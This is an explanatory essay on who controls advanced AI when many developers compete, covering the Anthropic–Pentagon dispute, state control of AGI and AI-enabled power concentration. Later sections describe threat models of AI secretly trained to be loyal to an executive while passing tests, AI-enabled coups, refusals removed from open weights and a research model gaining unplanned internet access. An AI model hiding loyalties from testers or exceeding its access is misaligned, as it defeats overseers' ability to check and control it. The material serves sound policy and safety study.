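# Control and containment of advanced AI in a world of many developers

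## What a world of many AI developers looks like

The control and containment of advanced AI is the problem of who decides what highly capable AI systems do and how to keep such a system from causing large-scale harm once its usual limits are gone. Early writing on the subject mostly pictured a single project building the first powerful machine. In December 2026, however, a few American firms and a larger number of Chinese ones build systems of roughly similar strength, under different laws and for different purposes, and some publish their systems for anyone to copy.

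### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, though researchers define the threshold differently. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The report adds that the first such system will already outdo people at many things, since current models do. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has a separate definition from each author, most of which combine human-level performance on tasks that matter with breadth across fields and some autonomy.

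Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly, as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. Such a system remains hypothetical.

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its controller wants. The controller is whoever can in practice decide what the system does, or stop it. Intent alignment doesn't require the controller's aims to be good, so an intent-aligned system controlled by a fraudster would try to help with fraud.

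A modern AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers send requests over the internet. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them and alter them. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Few releases include all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can therefore run and change these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch. The ability to download weights matters most for control, because a developer can cut off a customer of a closed model but cannot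 recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

### One power or several

Students of international relations call the world unipolar when it has one great power, bipolar when it has two, and multipolar when it has three or more. Writers on AI borrowed these terms but usually distinguish only between one controller and several. In their usage, a unipolar world has one controller, human or AI, that can overrule all others, while a multipolar world has several independent controllers that hold AI of comparable strength and cannot overrule one another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the phrase "multipolar scenario" in this field. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, Arnold and Dakara define the phrase more loosely, as any scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world.

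Bostrom also named the most complete form of unipolar order, the singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), which writes up remarks he had published in 2002, defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory.

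The definition of a singleton is broad. It covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code could qualify if enough agents adopted it and could enforce it on one another. Many independent agents could pursue their own goals within a singleton, as citizens of a liberal state do, so a world with hundreds of competing AI firms might still be a singleton if one agency had secure authority over them all.

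A singleton makes the world unipolar and can head off any challenger. A world can also be unipolar without a singleton, because a state or firm that can overrule its rivals this year may lose that position the next. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main evidence was the long growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international institutions. This trend does not depend on AI or indicate when a singleton would form. He also described a much quicker route, in which an agency gains a decisive lead in AI and uses it to stop everyone else from catching up.

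### Developers, systems and controllers

Whether a world is multipolar depends on how many independent controllers of AI systems it has and how strong each one is. Discussions often confuse the number of controllers with the number of developers (the firms, states or groups that train systems) or the number of distinct systems.

If ten firms in one country each train their own model, and the government can order any of them to change or withdraw it, the ten models have a single controller wherever the government chooses to act. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the American company Anthropic had to pull earlier models in its Fable and Mythos lines because of government directives. The US government therefore decided whether customers could use models it had not trained.

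The same two product lines show that the number of systems depends on what is being counted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the pair as one underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos lacks those safeguards and is available only to organisations that Anthropic has approved. Someone interested in the technology would count one system, while someone interested in what users can do with it would count two.

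Genewein and colleagues point out that a digital system can be copied exactly, including its memory, and that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances working in parallel. If one firm runs all of these instances, they still have a single controller.

When a developer releases a model with open weights, thousands of organisations can download it, and each decides what its own copy does. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, anticipated a commercial version of this, in which a company might sell its AI to a range of organisations, modified for their various goals. One AI would then in a sense have taken over the world, but the agents doing the work would serve much of society. The guide calls this spread of control the usual outcome of technological development, and concludes that an AI can be enormously capable in total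 without being a single strategic force.

Open weights let thousands of people decide what a capable system does, but they do not create thousands of separate centers of power. A small company with a downloaded model lacks the computers, staff and money of a leading laboratory, and if it rents its servers, their owner can switch the model off. It is unclear whether open weights increase the number of powers that can stand up to the leader.

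### The field in December 2026

A handful of companies in the United States can build leading models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists three firms that began as model builders (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) and four technology companies that started in other businesses (Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia). Gul regards the frontier as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, was about three months behind.

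Dozens of companies train competitive models in China, which has no comparable trio. Gul stresses how varied the companies' origins are. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and the phone maker Xiaomi all maintain model families, as do smaller specialists such as MiniMax and StepFun. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, so a firm can evidently become an important developer without American hardware.

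Two 2026 articles describe Chinese firms as months behind American ones but disagree about whether they are catching up. *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) reported in September that Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba were rapidly closing the American lead. Two months later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers) took hold.

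Public rankings also omit the stronger models that the leading laboratories have not released. Raschka cautions that developers may have reached their published scores earlier in private. Anthropic's engineers, for instance, used Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for otherwise infeasible software migrations before customers had access. The gap between two developers could therefore be larger or smaller than it appears in public rankings, depending on what each has not released.

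Use is spread differently from capability. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese firms had built seven of those eight. The figures cover only one marketplace, but they suggest that developers slightly behind the frontier hand control of their models to the most other people.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls the AI world bipolar at the level of states. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had about 15 per cent, while the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea were trying to establish themselves. China has a comprehensive plan, called military-civil fusion, to get technologies such as AI to its army faster. The United States intervenes case by case. According to Mozilla, it debated a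 ban in the summer of 2026, when an American laboratory returned to open weights, and decided against one.

Segal nonetheless treats the leading firms as powers in their own right. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. When Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, even as American forces relied on its Claude model for operations in Iran. AI has two main powers if we count states, but three leaders with many others close behind if we count firms. Which count is more appropriate depends on how far a government can direct the companies on its soil.

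### Why a small gap matters, and what could close the field

A leading developer would need time to turn its technical lead into the power to overrule its rivals. Bostrom calls a sufficient lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority for complete world domination. If the follower is three months behind, then in three months it will be able to do whatever the leader's newest system can do now, including defend itself. The leader would have to plan and complete its bid for supremacy within those three months, against opponents who may already have powerful AI and, in the case of states, armies. A smaller gap makes such a bid less likely to succeed and the world more likely to stay multipolar.

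Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissenting note to KatjaGrace's guide, gave an economic reason to expect the same result. New technologies usually spread because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by hoarding them, and a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. In 2014, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a project that spends a hundred billion dollars needs only a hundredfold rise, so the growth of AI budgets has weakened this part of the argument.

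An intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good set out in 1965, could overturn this picture. AI systems would take over part of AI research and produce better systems, or cheaper ones that a laboratory could run in greater numbers, and these would do still more research. Genewein and colleagues explain that such a loop could in principle make growth faster than exponential, because the growth rate would itself rise as the systems improved.

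If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could become a large one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, larger investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 is 11.25, which they round down). At that pace, a developer three months ahead has about 1.8 times the effective compute of its follower. If AI-driven research raised the pace to tenfold a month, the same three months would amount to a factor of 1,000. Capability may well grow more slowly than compute, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Still, a follower could stay three months behind and fall much further behind in capability. Bostrom made the same point about a project that starts its own acceleration just after the leader. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the resulting strategy of racing to build the first self-improving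 AGI and hoping it improves fast enough to eclipse rivals who were only slightly behind.

Nobody knows whether the loop will run that fast. Each advance may take more research effort than the last, and in finite systems frictions usually turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues say that the automation of AI research has only just begun and that it is unknown at what point frictions will slow progress. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI speeds up AI research. The claim that slower progress could also lead to dominance has weaker support. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogies that even gradual progress could give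 one project a decisive lead, but later wrote that the argument contained a big mistake.

The number of controllers can also fall without an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's book raises the possibility that a government that expects one may decide to monitor the leading projects or take them over. Several developers would then answer to a single authority, though the gap between their models would be as small as before.

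A world with this many developers raises two questions. The first is who controls the systems. It could be the firms that train them, the governments that can give those firms orders, the people who download the weights, or perhaps eventually the systems themselves. The second is whether anyone can contain a capable system without safeguards against serious harm, such as trained refusals, monitoring or access limits, when other developers can build an equally capable one within months.

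## What it means to control an AI system

Controlling an AI system here means being able to decide what it does or to stop it, and several parties usually share that ability. One company may train a model, another may own the computers that run it, a customer may give it tasks, and a government may have legal authority over all of them. It therefore helps to divide control into separate powers and ask who holds each.

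### The powers that make up control

A developer sets a model's values and habits in training, including which requests it tends to refuse, and every copy inherits them. Customers can't easily change these habits while the developer keeps the weights private. In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency needed Anthropic's help to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

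The developer also writes usage rules, the terms that customers accept before they use a model. Software can enforce some of these rules, for instance by detecting and blocking a forbidden request, but others exist only in a contract. The developer of a closed model also controls who has access to it. It can choose its customers, as Anthropic does for Mythos, and can cut one off.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run or retrain it without the developer's help. Running it takes chips and electricity, so suppliers of both also have some control. A cloud company can switch off the servers it rents out, and a government can restrict chip exports, as the United States does for China. A chip maker has much less control over chips it has already delivered.

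Users decide most of what a model does from day to day by giving it tasks, within limits that others set. Governments can legally compel firms in their territory to act, as the US government did when its directives made Anthropic withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models.

Finally, someone may be able to stop the system. OpenAI described its own arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. A central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model that issues one command a second could still issue about 35 more in that time. The halt also depends on someone noticing the problem and giving the order, and it cannot stop a copy of the model on somebody else's computers.

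Who holds these powers depends on where the model runs. The table compares a closed model that customers use over the internet, the version of Claude that ran on Pentagon systems before the dispute described below, and an open-weight model that a government has downloaded.

| Power | Closed model on its developer's servers | Claude on Pentagon systems | Open-weight model on a government's own machines |
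|---|---|---|---|
| Setting values in training | Developer | Anthropic, for each new version | Original developer, then the government if it retrains the model |
| Writing usage rules | Developer | Anthropic, by contract only | The government, subject to any licence |
| Granting or cutting access | Developer | The Pentagon and its contractors for the copy they have; Anthropic for the next version | The government |
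| Holding the weights | Developer and its cloud hosts | Anthropic, and whoever hosts the Pentagon's copy | The government and everyone else with a copy |
| Supplying chips and power | Chip makers, cloud companies, utilities | Chip makers, cloud companies, utilities | Chip makers until delivery, then utilities |
| Giving orders as a user | Customers | Military staff and contractors | Government staff |
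| Commanding the firm by law | The developer's home government | US government | The developer's home government, which cannot recall the copy |
| Stopping the system | Developer or cloud host | The Pentagon or its contractors | The government |

Legal authority is a recognised right to decide. It is distinct from the practical ability to do so, and a party can have one without the other. A firm may have a contractual right to forbid a use that it cannot detect, and a thief who steals a model's weights can run the model without any right to. The controller is whoever has the practical ability. Authority still matters because courts and police can often turn it into practical ability, if the people and machines involved are within their reach.

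### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for this work eventually allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. According to Lin's order, the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

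In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy with a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the prohibition on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible things that legislators did not foresee when they wrote existing law. He dismissed the use of Claude in autonomous weapons because he thought it was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be.

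Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors. Or it might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Lin later observed that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

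Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk on 3 March.

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. In September it was ready to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD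 poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

Anthropic had sued in two courts on 9 March, because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The California case came before Lin, who ruled on 27 August for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system.

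The timing of the official risk assessment mattered a great deal to Lin. Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Michael called Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat. Two days later he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but she objected to the much broader penalties.

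The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the outcomes could differ because the second statute, from 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, and that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

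Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the petition, warning that the decision threatens every defence contractor (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November. Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude under the 2018 law.

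### The Pentagon's case

Anthropic wanted a lasting say over lawful uses of its technology, but armed forces need to know that their equipment will work in battle. Elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for military decisions. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology that reserves control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain whether they can rely on it.

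Michael gave two incidents as evidence. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. If a general must call a company during an operation, the company does have something like a veto. The second incident is weaker evidence, because Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

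Michael's memorandum also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. The evidence in Lin's court contradicted this. Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor and afterwards cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool on Claude Gov assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot block anything.

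The government then made a better argument, that Anthropic could train a future version to behave differently and testers might not notice. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such manipulation (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, his colleague Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Nobody can yet tell from a model's weights how it will behave, but the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test every new version before they approve it. OpenAI, Google and xAI train the models they supply too, so if a developer's power over training makes it a danger to the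 armed forces, replacing a firm that refused the contract clause with one that accepted it does not remove the danger.

### A firm's power against a state's

By the definition above, the Pentagon controlled its copy of Claude. Its staff gave the orders and could stop the system. If they had broken Anthropic's two prohibitions, Anthropic might never have found out. Anthropic's power came from the next version, which it could train as it chose or decline to supply. That power grows with time because models become outdated quickly. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

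Anthropic was therefore able to keep refusing unrestricted use, and the government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. But a refusal does little to hinder a government when other firms offer something nearly as good. Hegseth told Anthropic at the February meeting that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised the same concerns. If Anthropic had been years ahead of everyone else, he would have had to accept its terms, use force or do without its AI. So having several closely matched developers weakens each of them against the state, though it also prevents any one of them from dominating the rest.

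The state could also make refusal expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation. Henderson pointed out in her dissent that whichever firm replaced Anthropic would know what to expect if it refused a demand.

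Anthropic had two sources of strength. It could go to court, which would not help a firm in a country without independent judges. It also had a model that officials wanted. In April 2026, while suing the government, Anthropic discussed its new Mythos model with the White House, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to deploy it. Anthropic's lead in capability gave it a bargaining position, but only for as long as rivals had nothing comparable.

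### When the developer cannot see, or is not needed

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 shows how little a developer may know about how its system is used. Palantir's Maven targeting system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports attributing the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault in its software, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

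Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). He added that a human makes the final decision. The US military gave the same assurance about its use of AI in the conflict, according to Fox News. Amodei's ignorance fits the evidence in Lin's court that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models. A usage rule gives a developer little control if the developer cannot learn of breaches. The assurance about human decisions doesn't settle who was in control either, because an officer who approves hundreds of suggested targets in a day may have full legal authority but little time to exercise judgement. There is no public information on how much judgement officers exercised in this war.

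A government that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does not need a supplier's consent. If the Pentagon had used such a model, there would have been no contract clause to dispute and no next version for an angry supplier to withhold. Its engineers could have retrained the model themselves, and could even have removed its refusals, which is often easy with open weights.

For this independence, the government needs its own chips and specialists, and it has to accept a model slightly behind the best closed ones. The original developer also keeps some influence through training, since it may have left habits or hidden flaws that testers miss. This is awkward for an American agency because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The Pentagon would avoid a dispute with an American firm, but it would then be running a model from a rival state without understanding how that model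 works.

### How governments could take control of AGI

The most complete form of state control is nationalisation, where a government takes ownership of a firm or project. Softer forms leave the firm privately owned. Officials can require reports or licences, place staff inside a laboratory, forbid a release, attach conditions to contracts, or make requests that a firm would be unwise to refuse. Voluntary commitments such as the White House accord of September 2026 are milder still.

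Seth Herd, who writes on AI alignment, argued in March 2025 that governments will probably try to control AGI and keep it from others, and that they can do so without nationalising anyone. The argument has five premises:

1. States seek control of technologies that could change the balance of power among them, as they did with nuclear weapons, missiles and cryptography.
2. AGI would be such a technology. It could invent new weapons faster than people can, and if it could improve itself, the first state to have it might secure a permanent lead.
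3. Officials will recognise this in time to act, because evidence will build up before AGI arrives. National security staff will probably notice before politicians do.
4. Governments already have enough legal power over firms on their soil, through export controls on technology with military uses, the classification of research and the Defense Production Act. In a crisis they can quickly add more.
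5. Informal pressure can do the early work. Herd imagines two officials who visit each leading laboratory and ask to follow its progress, while mentioning their hope that matters need not become official.

Herd infers from these premises that a government could start by watching the laboratories and then direct them as AGI came closer. Herd leaves open whether governments would act soon enough to limit the spread of AGI, and whether the result would be good.

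The first premise is better supported as a claim about what states want than as one about what they achieve. By Herd's own account, governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons dramatically and of missiles moderately, but failed to control cryptography. A finished AI model resembles cryptography because it is a file that anyone can copy. Training a leading model is more like building nuclear weapons, because it takes large computing clusters that a government can find and inspect. State control should therefore work better before a model's weights leak or are released than after.

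One objection to the third premise is that an intelligence explosion could leave little time between convincing evidence and AGI. Herd replies that progress would have to be very fast to escape a determined government, because a laboratory's staff and managers live under that government's jurisdiction. The Anthropic dispute suggests that even a determined government can be slow. The Pentagon first made its demand in autumn 2025 and was still moving classified work to other suppliers a year later. Anthropic announced Mythos in April and had released Mythos 5.2 by November. A government could act faster in an emergency, but only if it had decided beforehand what to do.

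Officials may also lack the knowledge to direct a laboratory well. Herd concedes a gap in technical expertise, and the Pentagon showed one when it wrongly claimed that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model. A government that misunderstands a developer's powers may seize the wrong ones. For instance, it could insist on the right to give a model any order while the developer continued to shape the model's behaviour through training. Herd also considers whether a firm could pretend to comply while hiding its progress, but thinks this could not succeed for long.

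The legal premise is thinly researched. Herd disclaims any expertise in law and took the list of statutes largely from two chatbots. Later events partly support the premise. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act but relied on purchasing law, and the courts split over whether this was lawful. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This fits Herd's expectation that courts defer to governments in a crisis, but Lin had already blocked the parallel measures during the same war.

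Anthropic withstood informal pressure in the form of both private negotiation and open threats, while OpenAI reached an agreement within hours. Whether the pressure succeeded depends on the government's aim. One willing developer is enough if the government wants a capability for itself. But if it wants to keep AGI from spreading, which is the aim that interests Herd, it must control every developer able to build it, because a single holdout could defeat the policy.

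Many of those developers are also outside the United States. The US government has no authority over Chinese developers, and neither Washington nor Beijing can recall published weights. Herd accepts that if several countries reach a similar level, their governments would have to act together, and suggests that the United States and China might cooperate as the nuclear powers did to limit proliferation. Within each country, state control would leave fewer projects that could go wrong or fall into the wrong hands. But it could also replace a race between companies with a more hostile one between states, and it would put the remaining projects under a few leaders, who might use them to escape every check on their power.

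## Whether control ends up with a few leaders

Those leaders might be heads of government, company executives or an alliance of the two. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call a concentration of power extreme if it meets three conditions. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, meaning the ability to get the outcomes they want even when others resist. That actor or group must use this power to severely disempower a majority of people. Finally, their position must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

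Ordinary inequality, however severe, does not meet all three conditions. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar writes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and that the three richest men have around $1 trillion. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent, so even the most powerful still have rivals.

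A large market share also falls short of extreme concentration. By Stead and Hobbs's figures, Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, yet the US government can still restrict the company's exports to China. A dominant share matters mainly as a possible first step towards extreme concentration, because a firm that everyone depends on can begin to dictate terms.

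### How AI could remove the power to refuse

Even a dictator cannot rule alone. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to carry out decisions, and workers have to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, resign, leak a plan or go on strike, and a ruler who expects this may never give the order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this limit:

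1. A leader who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, needs a great deal of work done, including fighting, policing and administration.
2. So far only people have been able to do this work, so enough refusals could stop the leader.
3. AI systems, and the robots they control, will become able to do it instead.
4. A leader could have these systems put his or her orders above the law.
5. The leader would then no longer need the people who might have refused.

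No army can yet fight without human soldiers, so the argument concerns systems that do not yet exist. It also assumes that these systems will do what the leader wants. Hadshar notes in her 80,000 Hours profile that people seeking power may hesitate to use AI if they fear it could turn on them. Automation would not necessarily end refusal either, because a developer could train AI soldiers and officials to refuse illegal orders. Whether control ends up with a few leaders depends largely on whose instructions the systems put first.

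The number of helpers a leader needs depends on the task. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, but a coup may need far fewer. Hadshar said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army believed it had already won. A plotter might therefore need to automate only a small part of the armed forces. But those coups also depended on thousands of other soldiers choosing not to fight back, and mature democracies almost never have coups. A few hundred drones that obey the plotter could replace the battalion but wouldn't persuade everyone else to stand aside, so the plotter would also need some control over what people believe is happening.

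AI could also make a new regime harder to remove. Strikers have no leverage if machines can do their jobs, and Davidson and colleagues add that the ruler could replace even the coup's own supporters. Historically, a head of state has had to keep generals and senior officials content, and a chief executive has had to satisfy a board. Stead and Hobbs expect loyal AI systems to make both leaders less dependent on these people.

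### Loyal armies, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

A head of state could push openly for military AI that obeys them personally. This might at first look like an ordinary chain of command, especially if a rival power is automating its own forces and commanders are in a hurry. Later the leader could cancel an election and order the systems to act against anyone who objects. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about the armed forces, but they warn that AI loyal to a leader in civilian government could also help that leader watch, censor and target opponents until a coup from within succeeds.

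Armed forces usually buy new technology slowly, which might give critics time to notice a dangerous command structure. When the 80,000 Hours interviewer raised this, Hadshar replied that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years because its leaders feared a Nazi bomb. She also worries about slow procurement itself, because an institution with little practice in vetting AI might suddenly adopt a lot of it. She is right that care matters more than speed, but delay also extends the time in which human soldiers can refuse orders.

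The head of an AI company might corrupt the AI systems that an army buys. Davidson and colleagues describe how a chief executive could tell the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models would pass on the loyalty when they helped design their successors, and no human employee would need to know. The models would behave normally in tests, and after the government had installed them in its weapons and offices, they would act for the executive at a time the executive chose.

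Testers would have to discover a behaviour that the models show only in circumstances the testers may never think to create. Hadshar points out that if the company were far ahead of its competitors, its own AI might be the only AI capable of checking its systems. But the plotter would have to keep the loyalty from fading or being revealed early through each round of training, and a single employee or auditor who found it could expose the plan.

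A small group could also gain power by being the only people with access to the best AI. Davidson and colleagues imagine senior officials or executives using AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking to strengthen their position until they can stage a coup. They might, for instance, hack and disable many military AI systems at once. This route depends heavily on a large lead. If other developers can match the group's systems within weeks, the people it targets will soon have comparable AI to help them.

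Someone who seized one country would still have to overcome other states, several of them with nuclear weapons, to rule the world. The report concentrates on the seizure of a single country. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), a post that introduced the report, suggests that a would-be world ruler might do best to seize the United States first, or whichever country leads in AI.

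### Entrenchment without a coup

Hadshar gives more weight than Davidson does to slower changes that don't require a coup. In one of her examples, the United States still holds elections, but parties choose their candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies that built them. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever offers the most generous state payments. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, so voting no longer affects the decisions that matter most.

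Control could end up with a few leaders because governments would have less reason to care about their citizens. Healthy, educated people currently do more productive work and pay more tax, so governments benefit from looking after them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and economies have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. That need would disappear if taxes on AI profits paid for everything. In their argument, this could happen without anyone plotting it, and the result might not be rule by a few people. Humans could instead lose influence to AI systems and to institutions that nobody steers.

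Countries that depend on oil are a partial comparison for economies that depend on AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar gave rough figures for oil's share of government revenue: about 30 per cent in Norway, 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a democracy. It may have stayed one because it had strong institutions before it found oil, which would suggest that today's democracies have a good chance of surviving automation. Or 30 per cent may be too small a share to undermine democracy, which would suggest that an economy run almost entirely on AI would be much more dangerous. There are too few of these countries to tell which explanation is right.

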